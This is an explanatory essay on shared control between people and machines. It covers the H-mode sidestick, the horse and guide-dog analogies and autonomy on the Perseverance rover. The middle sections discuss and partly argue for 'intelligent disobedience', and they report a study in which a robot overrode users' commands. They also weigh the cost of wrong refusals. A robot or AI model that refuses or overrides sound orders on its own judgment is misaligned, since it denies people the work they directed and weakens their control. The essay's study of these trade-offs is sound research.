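NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) turned the metaphor into a control system called H-mode. Its main component is an active sidestick, a joystick with motors that can push back against the user's hand. *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, by Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, described the first trials in 2006. A small group of people used the stick to start and stop a simulated vehicle, keep their distance from a vehicle in front, and change between loose and tight rein. During the last two tasks, they also had a second job to occupy their attention. The person and the automation sometimes used different limits for a dangerous distance, so they had to compromise by pushing on the stick.

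For part of the study, a researcher behind a curtain played the automation, using a second, linked stick. Participants knew this. The arrangement let the team try out signals before programming them, and they settled on a small vocabulary. Vibrations showed danger and the degree of automation, and the stick pushed away from hazards. A double tick was a request for a change of speed or distance, and the user switched to tight rein by gripping the stick firmly. Goodrich and colleagues report that most of this vocabulary matched what people expected. The trials helped develop the design but could not show that it was safer than an ordinary autopilot.

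Goodrich and colleagues also worked out what should happen when a pilot and an aircraft's automation disagree. On a tight rein, the automation gives little or no help until it detects a conflict, such as other traffic. It then alerts the pilot, and if the conflict becomes severe enough, it pushes the stick toward safety. A pilot who does nothing will feel the aircraft turn away, but one who needs to continue can push back. Once the pilot has shown a clear and informed intention to continue, the automation may reduce or stop its resistance, which leaves the final decision to the pilot.

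On a loose rein, the aircraft flies whole procedures, including take-off and landing, while the pilot rests a hand on the stick and feels its commands. At major decision points it waits for a sign that the pilot is paying attention. One such point is decision height, where a pilot must commit to landing or climb away. If the pilot doesn't confirm that it is safe to land, the aircraft breaks off the approach. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but adds a safe default if the pilot doesn't approve.

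Goodrich and colleagues limited how far ahead the automation would plan, so that the pilot would have to take part at regular intervals. The designer of a robot that must cope alone for hours would want the opposite. Goodrich's group planned two larger simulator studies, one comparing H-mode with manual control and conventional automation.

### H-mode in cars

*Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes DLR's test of the idea in a driving simulator. Ten people aged 18 to 59 used a sidestick to drive along a winding two-way road in four settings. In manual mode the driver did everything. On tight rein the car nudged the driver toward the lane, and on loose rein it steered with much stronger forces, though the driver still had to add a little in curves and to accelerate. Under full automation drivers could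 take their hands off the stick. They also had a visual search task on a separate screen.

The more the car did, the more attention the drivers had for other things. They completed an average of 6.6 search tasks while driving manually and 35.2 under full automation. They also rated full automation highly before they experienced a failure. At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. The five drivers on loose rein at that moment all stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane, while the five under full automation all left the road.

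Flemisch and colleagues call these data preliminary, and ten drivers is a very small sample. But the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If five of the ten would have left the road under either setting, the chance that all five would be in the fully automated group is 1 in 252. The cause is less certain. Drivers on loose rein kept a hand on the stick, while those in the fully automated group didn't need to, so hand position may explain the result as much as anything the drivers felt through the stick. A third group, holding a stick that gave no feedback, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

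Later work moved from continuous steering toward requests for whole manoeuvres. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014) discusses H-mode alongside Conduct-by-Wire, a system in which the driver picks a manoeuvre and the car performs it. The German project Vorreiter, begun in 2016, borrowed the short signals that riders use to start or stop a longer sequence of behavior. In the system described in *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022), the car shows which manoeuvres are possible, and the driver requests one by pushing, twisting or swiping the steering wheel. The car carries it out if it assesses the manoeuvre as safe, and the driver can cancel with the opposite gesture.

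Twenty-six people tried this in a simulator, in sessions of about four hours. In every condition, more than 75 percent of situations ended as they should have. Drivers preferred pushing and twisting to swiping, and when the car did the steering, they preferred pushing and twisting even to manual driving. The system did worse when drivers had to steer and make requests with the same wheel. A push too gentle to count as a request could slowly steer the car into the next lane. The car evidently could not tell the two kinds of signal apart, as a horse learns to do with signals from its rider's hands.

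A car that is allowed to decline requests can also decline them wrongly. Herzberger and colleagues counted justified refusals separately from requests that the car could have carried out but didn't. The second count combines wrong refusals with gestures the car failed to recognize, so it doesn't show how often the car misjudged safety. Herzberger and colleagues regard these failures as the safer kind of error, which is reasonable as long as staying in lane is safe, but less so when the lane is about to end.

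### A year with horses

The H-metaphor describes a trained horse and an experienced rider. In *Horse as Teacher*, Jain and Gardner-McCune (2023) studied how that partnership begins. Eakta Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, spent a year observing classes at the university's Horse Teaching Unit and interviewing trainers and horse owners. According to ZDNET's *How horses can inform the future of robot-human interaction*, she decided after a few months that watching wasn't enough and took weekly riding lessons for six months. Jain and Gardner-McCune then looked for recurring themes in the notes, interviews and journal entries.

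A horse's ears point toward whatever has its attention. University of Florida's *How a horse whisperer can help engineers build better robots* suggests that a robot could have ears that turn toward a knock at the door, or that a car could show the driver which side a pedestrian is on. Such a signal would also help a supervisor notice what a robot has missed. If the robot's ears stay pointed at the door while a child comes down the stairs, it may not have detected the child.

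Another finding concerned respect, which trainers say a horse shows by matching its handler's pace and giving the handler room. Science News' *How understanding horses could inspire more trustworthy robots* reports that trainers wait for these signs in simple exercises before moving on to harder ones. Trust may develop later, but even experienced riders can't take it for granted. ZDNET describes suggestions such as hospital robots that stop and start with the nurse they follow, load-carrying robots that learn one person's walking speed, and delivery robots with a fixed order for who gives way.

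Engineers still have to test the ideas from this fieldwork on robots. The staged training looks like a promising way to delegate. A horse gets harder tasks after doing well on easy ones, much as the delivery robot of Basich and colleagues gained the right to act unsupervised through earlier approvals. Signs of respect may transfer less well. A horse that gives its handler room on the ground shows a general readiness to respond, which also affects how it will behave under a saddle. But an engineer can program a robot to step back from people without changing anything else about it, so a nurse could infer very little about its other behavior from the step back, and might trust the robot more than it deserves.

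A robot can respect a person without obeying every command. Science News gives the example of a self-driving car that stops to avoid hitting something even though its passenger has told it to continue. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Rebellion and Disobedience in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Jain and J. Cortney Bradford look to human-horse interaction for insights into robots that disobey. In *Rebellion and Disobedience in Human-Robot Interaction (RaD-HRI)*, Briggs, Law and colleagues propose to examine situations in which a robot may need to disobey to work well with people.

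"Disobedience" can be a misleading word even for horses. *No More Evasion* (2025) objects that the word blames the horse for not complying and overlooks the various motivations behind unwelcome behavior. Similarly, a robot that stays put when told to move may have refused, misheard or broken down, and the person needs to know which, because each calls for a different response.

### Intelligent disobedience

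Guide dogs are a more exact model of refusal. The blind handler knows the route and gives commands such as "forward" and "left". The dog steers around obstacles and stops at kerbs and steps. At a crossing, the handler listens to the traffic and decides when to go, but if the handler says "forward" as a car approaches, a trained dog will not move. Trainers use the term "intelligent disobedience" for refusing a command because obeying it would cause harm that the handler has not noticed.

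The dog's authority is narrow. It can refuse to step into the road, but it doesn't choose another destination. When it refuses, the pair stay on the pavement, which is nearly always safe, and the handler feels the refusal at once through the harness. The handler can then listen again, feel the ground with a foot or ask a passer-by before repeating the command. The dog can also see the car, so p_R is lower than p_H for the question of whether the road is clear.

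In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) proposed building a robot that could do a guide dog's job, including refusing unsafe commands and insisting on a different course of action. This is harder than avoiding obstacles because the robot would have to work out what the handler wants to achieve, predict what would happen if it obeyed, and recognize that the result would defeat the handler's purpose. It would then need a safer alternative and a way to tell the handler why it had stopped.

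In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), Mirsky extends the argument to artificial teammates in general. She objects that most cooperative AI systems follow instructions even when doing so is unsafe or counterproductive. She proposes a scale of agency, discusses how disobedience would differ at each level, and suggests initial boundaries. A robot that abandons its orders to pursue its own plan has much more authority than one that can only veto an order, as a guide dog does, and it can do much more damage if it is wrong.

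### The argument that a robot should sometimes disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) gave the case for disobedience a mathematical form in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. They are more likely to order an action the more valuable it is to them:

P(order o) ∝ exp(Q(o)/β)

Q(o) is the value of the ordered action to the person, and β measures how prone they are to error. The robot doesn't know these values at first, but each order is evidence about them. It can use all the orders so far to estimate the value of every available action, then choose the action with the highest estimate.

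Such a robot can expect to do at least as well as one that always obeys, because the ordered action is one of its options:

max over a of E[Q(a) | orders] ≥ E[Q(o) | orders]

The left side is the expected value of the action the robot chooses, and the right side is the expected value of obeying. If the person never makes mistakes, the ordered action is always best, so the two sides are equal and the robot always obeys. If the person does make mistakes, the robot can do better than always obeying only by sometimes disobeying.

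Suppose a passenger has taken a driverless taxi to the same office on forty mornings, and on the forty-first enters the same street name in a town 300 km away. The earlier trips make a mistake likely, so the taxi would serve the passenger badly if it set off without comment. A human driver would ask. The inequality compares only obeying with overriding, but asking is usually better than either when a reply takes two seconds.

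The argument also depends on the robot's model of the person, which it uses to calculate both sides of the inequality. Milli and colleagues found that robots performed worse when they were wrong about which features of a situation the person cared about, or about how often the person made mistakes. They also studied how a robot might detect that its model is wrong. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

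### A robot that stopped taking orders

In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested how people react when a robot puts the mission ahead of their commands. Ten students each played the leader of a team exploring a planet. They had to find boxes that stood for rocks and solve the multiplication problem inside each one. They also directed a robot by voice to a place where it could transmit the results to a spacecraft. The mission failed if they did not transmit within four minutes. The robot was a simulation on a screen, though the students believed they were controlling a real one in another room.

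Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed commands and three with a robot that could also act on its own decisions. The second robot gave each of its goals a priority, calculated as importance multiplied by urgency. Importance was the expected benefit minus the cost. The priority of obeying commands stayed constant at

(1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600.

The urgency of transmitting rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240 seconds, so its priority after t seconds was

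(1,800 − 200) × 0.46 × t/240 ≈ 3.07t.

This passes 600 after about 196 seconds. From then on, the robot would start a transmission whether or not the student had told it to. It would begin looking for a good transmission point earlier, after 150 seconds. When it refused a command, it gave a reason, such as that it could not stop because it was searching for a place to transmit.

| Average per student, over three runs | Robot that only obeyed | Robot that could decide |
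|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |

The gains in transmissions and the drop in commands were statistically clear, but the improvement in correct answers could be due to chance (p = .08). The robot that could decide refused commands from nine of the ten students, yet they rated it almost the same as the other robot for appearing to disobey (4.6 versus 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 9). They also rated it as more helpful and more like a member of the team.

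Schermerhorn and Scheutz had a hidden assistant type out what the students said, so that the robot would not ignore a command because it had misheard. But the experiment shows only that people accept a robot that is right to refuse. A timer that the researchers had set to suit the task determined when the robot refused, and the robot never checked whether a particular command was harmful. The researchers left for later work what they called "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's decisions hurt the team. They also suspected that people might be less relaxed about disobedience from a robot in the same room.

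### When the robot is wrong to refuse

A robot that is confident but wrong will refuse correct orders. This is a serious objection to intelligent disobedience because most orders are sound, so even a fairly accurate robot will have many chances to refuse one by mistake. Suppose the survey robot receives 1,000 orders, 20 of which would get it stuck. If it refuses 90 percent of the harmful orders and 5 percent of the sound ones, it will refuse 18 harmful orders and 49 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of its refusals will be mistakes.

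Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time a refusal loses. As before, getting stuck loses 1,000 minutes, interrupting the engineer loses 5, and each minute of waiting loses one more. We also assume the engineer always settles the matter correctly and the robot accepts the answer.

| Wait for a reply | Gain from 18 correct refusals | Loss from 49 wrong refusals | Net gain, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
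| 2 seconds | about 17,900 | about 250 | about 17,700 |
| 25 minutes | 17,460 | 1,470 | 15,990 |
| 1 day | −8,010 | 70,805 | −78,815 |

When humans reply quickly, the robot should refuse even though most of its refusals are wrong. A guide dog is in the same position, since an unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds and a missed car may kill both dog and handler. When a reply takes a day, even correct refusals lose time. But if getting stuck would lose 20,000 minutes, letting the robot refuse would save about 263,000 minutes over the 1,000 orders.

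The robot's mistakes in the table are spread at random, but real mistakes often share a cause. A robot that takes shadows for pits will refuse every order to cross a shadow. If it is also allowed to override a repeated order, the engineer cannot get it moving.

One reply is to let the robot resist an order but let the person override it. The H-mode aircraft resists a dangerous command but gives way when the pilot insists. This works only if the person insists for a good reason, so Goodrich and colleagues require an informed intention. Someone who relies on an old photograph to confirm an order may have less information than the robot. A second reply, modeled on the guide dog, is to let the robot refuse only by doing something safe, usually stopping. That limits the harm from a wrong refusal, but stopping isn't always safe. Basich and colleagues, for example, forbade a car to stop in the oncoming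 lane.

Milli and colleagues' preference for obedience is a third reply, and it suits a robot whose model of the person may be incomplete. But a bias toward obedience is wrong when the robot can see a danger that the person can't, as a guide dog often can. Designers can set the bias separately for each type of order. For example, a robot might refuse to drive over an edge that its sensors have measured but accept an order to study a rock that it rates as worthless.

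### How much of the analogy survives a long delay

Continuous touch is the first part of the horse-and-rider model to fail when signals are delayed. If a signal took 25 minutes to make the round trip, a rider adjusting the reins once a second would make 1,500 adjustments before feeling the horse respond to the first. Touch can still help someone who shares control of a robotic arm beside them and, to a lesser extent, an astronaut directing a robot from orbit. Flemisch and colleagues describe an intermediate case, the driver of a horse cart, who has no contact through seat and legs and has to manage with reins, voice and sometimes a whip. A team on Earth directing a distant robot has no equivalent of the reins either.

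The team can still learn from a record what a rider learns by touch. The robot can report where it hesitated, which paths it rejected and how sure it was, and the team can use this when writing the next instructions. The rule about slowing down applies only in part. A rover that becomes unsure can slow down and look for another way, but it can't bring anyone back into the decision before it has to choose, so it needs a further rule for what to do when slowing down hasn't helped.

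Horse and rider also share physical risk, which gives each a reason to care where the other is going. Their risks are not identical, since a branch that clears the horse's back may hit the rider in the face. Similarly, trainers have to teach guide dogs to allow for obstacles at the handler's head height. A robot has no stake of its own in the outcome. Its designers must write the loss from an accident into its software, and any loss they leave out will not affect its choices. A remote operator is also physically safe, and may be less alert as a result. The analogy therefore fails on shared risk when the operator is remote, but this has one advantage, because a team can send a robot on a one-way trip that a sensible horse would refuse.

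A horse's fear of harm works just as well without a rider, so distance from people doesn't weaken it. Engineers don't know how to build an equivalent. Evolution has made horses wary of many things that no trainer thought to list, but this wariness also causes frequent false alarms. Trainers reduce these by "sacking", or exposing a young horse to harmless but startling objects, such as a sack, until it ignores them. A robot's caution is limited to what its sensors can detect and what its designers or training data covered. Limits on tilt, temperature and wheel slip partly make up for this because they can stop a robot without identifying the hazard. However, they take effect only once something has begun to go wrong, while a nervous horse may refuse to take the first step.

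Long training together carries over best to a distant robot, because most of it can happen before the robot leaves. A team can rehearse with a replica on Earth, learn how the robot behaves when it is unsure, and widen its authority one type of terrain at a time. Flemisch and colleagues stress that inconsistent handling makes a horse tense and may lead it to ignore its rider. With a distant robot, the greater danger is probably confusion among the people who command it, because the staff changes and each person needs to know what colleagues have allowed the robot to do. Engineers can copy what one robot has learned to every other robot of the same design, which no horse trainer can do. But they can also change a robot's behavior overnight with a software update, and the team then has to rehearse again before relying on what it learned earlier.

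## Perseverance on Mars: driving, choosing targets and scheduling without a reply from Earth

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to collect rock samples and look for signs of ancient microbial life. Its team on Earth sends it a plan, usually once a sol, and the rover carries out the plan alone. The team decides where the rover should go and what to study. Over the course of the mission, they have let it work out for itself how to get around obstacles and exactly where it is, and choose which nearby rocks to measure with a laser and when to start each activity. As one of the rover's drivers explains in JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Is Breaking Records*, the team gives the rover specific stops along a route and it chooses how to reach them.

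### How the rover chooses a path

Engineers call the self-driving system AutoNav and its path planner ENav, short for Enhanced Navigation. Toupet, Ono and colleagues describe the planner in *Enhanced Autonomous Navigation on the Perseverance Mars Rover*, a 2026 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*. AutoNav repeats five steps as the rover moves:

1. Two cameras, mounted side by side, photograph the ground ahead. A nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so software can work out how far away each point is.
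2. The software turns these distances into a height map, a grid with one height for each cell. It also makes a cost map, which gives each cell a penalty for being hard to cross.
3. ENav lays out a branching tree of possible paths and ranks them by how well each would bring the rover toward its next stop.
4. Starting from the top of the ranking, ENav checks whether the wheels and body would safely clear the ground along each path.
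5. The rover starts along the best path that passed the check, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

The distance to a point in the first step is

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift between the pictures

A small error in measuring the shift causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large at 12 m as at 6 m. This is one reason to plan only a short way ahead. According to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), ENav considers about 1,700 paths at a time, typically within 6 m of the rover. It scans up to about 15 m ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

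The fourth step is the most important for safety and takes the most computing. To predict exactly how the rover would sit on rough ground, software would have to simulate six wheels and a jointed suspension settling into place, repeatedly along every path. The rover's main processors, built to survive radiation, are too slow for that. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) proposed a shortcut called ACE, which calculates the worst position the rover could be in rather than its exact position.

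A simplified rover with one front wheel, one rear wheel and invented measurements shows the idea. Its belly hangs 60 cm above the midpoint between the bottoms of the wheels. The ground where the front wheel might roll is between 0 and 10 cm high, and the ground where the rear wheel might roll is between −5 and 5 cm. The belly is lowest if both wheels find the lowest spots:

60 + (0 − 5)/2 = 57.5 cm

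If the tallest rock underneath is 35 cm high, the belly will clear it by at least 22.5 cm. IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* reports that ENav also widens the area where each wheel might roll, to allow for slipping. If the wider area in front contains a dip 20 cm deep, the guaranteed clearance falls to 12.5 cm. A rover that needs 15 cm would then reject the path, even though its wheel would probably miss the dip.

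ACE therefore rejects some safe paths. It should never accept a path where the terrain would hit the rover's body, as long as the height map is right and the ground holds firm. In an open area, the rover loses little by rejecting a safe path, because another is usually nearby. Among dense boulders, it may run out of paths and have to stop.

ENav doesn't have time to check every path. It works down the ranking, stops at a cut-off and takes the best path it has checked, so it can miss a better one further down, as *MLNav* (2022) explains. If the only safe path is at the bottom, ENav has to check them all. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) and *MLNav* propose using machine learning to improve the ranking, so that ACE checks the promising paths first. This is a cautious use of a learned model because ACE still checks the path before the rover takes it.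 A bad prediction would waste computing time or lengthen the route, but would not put the rover on a path that ACE had rejected.

### What the rover gained by steering itself

Earlier Mars rovers could avoid obstacles too, but they had to stop to plan each stretch of driving. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that Sojourner, which landed in 1997, stopped every 13 cm, and that Spirit and Opportunity could go up to half a metre between stops. Perseverance has faster cameras and an extra computer that only processes images, so it can plan the next stretch while it drives.

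In June and July 2023, Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. A straight route, including two stops for science, would have been 520 m long. The rover drove 759 m, and much of the extra distance came from detours around rocks too small to see in the orbital images used for planning. The crossing took six sols of driving. Tyler Del Sesto, one of the rover's drivers, estimated that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more. This is an expert's guess, since no other rover has crossed the field.

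The gain was also large on easier ground. Perseverance drove nearly 5 km in its first 13 months. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team then gave AutoNav priority and covered about the same distance in 31 sols. They also cut back on science during those sols, so self-driving accounts for only part of the increase.

The farthest the rover has driven without human review is 699.9 m, over three sols. Its longest drive in a single sol was 411.7 m on 19 June 2025, which took about 4 hours and 24 minutes according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). For 403 of those metres, the rover chose its own way around obstacles. But Maimone, Verma and colleagues explain in *Roving on the Edge* that the record also took careful planning on Earth. The team had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm,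 allowed for the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of its cameras, and timed a mid-drive check of its heading so it wouldn't have to wait for the Sun to sink lower.

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 km, according to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*. This passed Opportunity's total of 45.16 km, the previous record for any vehicle on another world. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive that far, compared with nearly 15 for Opportunity. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had driven 38.15 km.

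NASA usually describes over 90 percent of Perseverance's driving as autonomous. Robotics Center gives 6.2 percent for Curiosity, and *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making* (Leong, 2026) gives roughly 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity. Better software helps explain the difference between Perseverance and Curiosity, but so do stronger wheels. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) notes that Perseverance inherited much of its mobility hardware from Curiosity, but its wheels were more durable. Small, sharp rocks began to make holes in Curiosity's wheels early in its mission, and NASA quotes engineer Jennifer Trosper as saying that the rover's AutoNav didn't avoid such rocks. Perseverance's team could let it choose its own path with less worry about this damage.

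The figure of 90 percent also needs some explanation. Maimone and colleagues break down the distance driven up to 11 December 2025 by the mode the rover was in:

| What the rover does | Distance | Share of total | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers around obstacles itself | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 92.7 m an hour |
| Follows the team's path but stops for an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% | 91.3 m an hour |
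| Follows the team's path regardless of its own terrain analysis | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82.5 m an hour |

The rover therefore chose its own path over about three quarters of the distance. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, by Nash, Verma and colleagues, gives the more careful wording that the self-driving system was used to "execute or evaluate" 90 percent of the distance, so the higher figure seems to include ground the rover analysed while following a path people had chosen. Three quarters is still far above any earlier rover's share, and it better measures how much authority the rover has had over its path.

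(These distances add up the movements the team commanded, which came to 42.3 km by that date. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives 39.96 km for the same day, so totals from different sources don't always match.)

### Limits on driving, and who can change them

When Perseverance landed, ENav could not route it over ground that tilted more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst results of a Curiosity test rover on pure sand. The limit allowed nearly all the driving the rover needed on the crater floor for three years. Then, from March to May 2024, the rover encountered steeper, rockier ground where AutoNav could not drive at all.

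Maimone and colleagues describe how engineers dealt with this by changing the rover's command sequences, raising limits such as the maximum tilt after running many randomized simulations, and rewriting parts of the software. Perseverance later became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees using autonomous navigation. When the engineers set the original tilt limit, which may look too cautious now, they had no experience of how this rover would behave on Martian slopes.

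The team normally tests new software on a full-size replica of the rover on Earth. But engineers had removed some of the replica's wheel motors for a durability test, so the team couldn't finish testing an update due in August 2025. They installed the update on Perseverance anyway, but kept its new driving features switched off until they had tested them.

Some hazards don't appear in a height map. ENav can measure a rock or a steep slope, but NASA says it doesn't detect sand. The drivers mark sandy places on the rover's map as keep-out zones, which the rover must avoid regardless of what its cameras show. The drivers can also misjudge the ground. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, they expected a hill called Summerland Trail to be simple, but the wheels had so little grip that many drives ended early. They had to try driving across the slope and backwards before the rover reached firmer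 ground.

To address this weakness, *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) adds a learned model that estimates hazards from how the ground looks. A higher estimate makes the rover less likely to choose a path, and the rover stops with a fault if the estimate exceeds a set limit. The tests used a rover on Earth with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. The model would influence which ground counts as dangerous, so its errors would matter more than those of a model that only ranks paths for ACE to check. But ACE would still check clearance, and wrongly labeling sand as safe would leave the rover no worse off than it is now, provided that people keep marking keep-out zones.

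In late 2024, Perseverance had trouble on a 75 m stretch of ground with almost no visible features. The rover needs such features for visual odometry, which compares pictures to measure how far it has moved and detect whether its wheels are slipping. The method has worked 99.83 percent of the time over the mission, but 34 failures, or 42 percent of the total, occurred on that stretch, and two drives ended in faults.

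For the next drive, the team switched off the standard protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m, because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward, and the ground there had proved firm. In terms of the ask-or-act formula, the rover had less information than usual, but the team had good reason to think it could recover from a mistake. The measurements kept failing for another 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more detail and they returned to normal.

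### Why a rover that can avoid rocks still had to ask where it was

Visual odometry measures how far the rover has moved since the last picture, not where it is on a map. Each measurement has a small error, and the errors add up, so after a long drive the rover's estimate of its position can be off by up to 35 m, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

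Uncertainty about the rover's position hardly affects how it avoids a rock, because the cameras show where the rock is relative to the wheels. But the drivers draw keep-out zones on an orbital map, so the rover can only avoid them if it can locate itself on that map. To be safe, it has to keep a margin around each zone at least as large as the uncertainty in its position.

Suppose there is a 20 m gap between two patches of sand, and the rover could be up to r metres from where it estimates it is. It has to stay r metres away from both patches, so the usable width is

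20 − 2r

On 2 February 2026, after a 159 m drive, the rover's position was uncertain by 8.4 m. That would leave a gap of 3.2 m, barely enough for a vehicle 2.7 m wide. At 10 m of uncertainty the gap would close, even if the rover's position estimate were exactly right, and the rover would have to stop and wait for people to tell it where it was.

For most of the mission, the rover ended a drive by sending a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to orbital images and sent back the rover's position with the next plan. This could take a day or more. Longer plans had to stay within what the rover could do without a position correction, although AutoNav could have kept avoiding rocks for much longer. The rover's first three-sol drive, in early 2022, covered 509.75 m, and three sols is the longest plan Nash and colleagues report.

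### Matching a panorama to a map from orbit

Mars Global Localization lets the rover do the specialists' matching itself. The team plans to run it once a sol, after the driving is done. First the rover uses the Sun to work out which way it is facing. It then takes five overlapping pairs of pictures covering a full circle, and software corrects them for differences in brightness. The software then uses each pair to calculate the distance to points on the ground, as AutoNav does.

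Next the software rearranges the pictures into a view from directly above. It makes one grid of the ground's brightness, with cells 25 cm across, and another of its height, with cells 1 m across. It slides both over maps made from orbital images, scores how well they match at each position, and uses the best match to correct the rover's estimated position. The rover's heading is already known, so the software only has to search north-south and east-west, usually within 30 m of the estimate.

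The team tested the method on 264 panoramas that Perseverance had taken earlier in the mission. Nash and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.36 m, with 99 percent of the results within 0.93 m of the positions the specialists had found. The most common error was about 0.25 m, the width of one pixel in the orbital map. The test treated the specialists' positions as correct, so it measured how well the software agreed with people and would have counted any mistake they shared as a correct result.

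This makes the case for delegation unusually simple. On this question, a human answer is hardly more accurate than the rover's, but it takes a day or more to arrive, while the matching takes minutes. A large mistake could still be serious, because a rover that was wrongly sure of its position might drive straight into a keep-out zone. None of the 264 results was badly wrong, but that doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate of serious errors were p, the chance of seeing none in 264 independent tests would be

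(1 − p)²⁶⁴

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.1 percent, so the test alone can't rule out a serious error rate of about one in ninety. The test is also weaker evidence about kinds of terrain the rover had not yet visited. The team therefore also needed ways to reject bad answers.

### Trials that could not move the rover

The rover's main computers are too slow to run the matching quickly. Perseverance also carries a faster commercial processor, a smartphone chip from the mid-2010s, in the base station it used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Ingenuity had stopped flying, so the chip was available. However, it has no protection against radiation, which can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Simulations of a harsh radiation environment gave about 4,300 uncorrected memory errors a day for this chip, compared with 13 for the main computer, which corrects them.

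The team introduced the system in stages. They first showed that programs could run on the fast chip without disturbing anything else. In the second stage, the chip processed images from earlier drives, and the rover sent the results to Earth without using them. The third stage began with trials in shadow mode, in which the rover took new pictures and ran the whole process but didn't apply the answer.

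The rover may update its position only if the new position passes several checks. The fast chip calculates the position, restarts to clear its memory, and calculates it again. If the two answers agree, the main computer checks that the result arrived undamaged, that the match scored well enough on two measures of confidence, and that the correction isn't larger than a set maximum.

The first shadow trial, on 16 December 2024, failed because an image was corrupted on its way to the fast chip. In the next trial, on 24 January 2025, both calculations gave excellent answers, but they differed by 1 mm. The software rejected them because the rules required an exact match.

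A difference of 1 mm doesn't matter to a rover, but it was a sign that something was wrong with the memory. The team ran a memory test in June 2025 and found 15 places that could no longer hold their values reliably. Engineers wrote software to keep programs away from the damaged places, but new ones kept appearing. They eventually decided to accept two answers if the positions and uncertainties agreed to within 10 cm. This is less than half the width of a pixel in the finest orbital map, so the looser rule lost very little accuracy. If they had started with the looser rule, they might not have noticed the memory damage until it caused a larger error.

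The rover first used the system in regular operations on 2 February 2026. The first attempt stopped because one picture failed its check, but the next two gave identical answers. The rover corrected its estimated position by 1.27 m and reduced its uncertainty from 8.4 m to 1.5 m, which would have widened the usable passage through the 20 m gap from 3.2 m to 17 m. The error in the original estimate was much smaller than the 8.4 m the rover had to allow for. A second run, on 16 February after a 36 m drive, corrected the position by 35 cm.

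Shadow mode is a good way to decide whether to extend a robot's authority because the team can learn from a wrong answer without it affecting the robot. It found faults that testing on Earth might have missed, since the damage came from years of radiation on Mars. It works best when people can later check the answer, as they can with a position on a map. It is less useful for choosing a path, because nobody sees what would have happened on the path the rover didn't take.

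Calculating twice mainly protects against memory errors. If the method matched the wrong patch of ground, both calculations would probably be wrong in the same way, since they use the same pictures, map and method. The confidence measures and the limit on corrections are there to catch such mismatches. People on Earth still supply the orbital map, so they control where the rover can locate itself.

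JPL says the new method means the rover could now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth. When Nash and colleagues wrote in February 2026, the record without human review was still 699.9 m, and they were still working the system into daily planning. By October, Engadget reported that the rover was checking its position against orbital maps mid-drive. The team hopes to deal next with glare, which keeps the cameras from working when the Sun is in the wrong place.

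### Picking rocks to measure

A rover that drives farther in a sol gives scientists less time to choose what to study. Ken Farley, the mission's project scientist, said in 2023 that something the team saw in the distance on one sol could be behind the rover on the next. When the rover stops somewhere new, scientists can't choose a nearby rock for it to study until its pictures reach Earth and the next plan goes out. Some instruments can take measurements without a chosen target, but SuperCam, which fires a laser at a small spot to find out what a rock contains, needs one.

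AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses targets while a rover waits for a reply from Earth. According to JPL, engineers first tried it on Opportunity in 2010, Curiosity has used it routinely since May 2016, and Perseverance has used it to aim SuperCam since 2022. The software takes a picture with the navigation camera and finds the outlines of rocks in it. It then measures features of each rock, rules out unsuitable ones, ranks the rest and points the instrument at the best.

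AEGIS chooses which rock to measure, using criteria that scientists set beforehand, such as a preference for bright or large rocks. It can't recognize a rock that is interesting for a reason they didn't specify.

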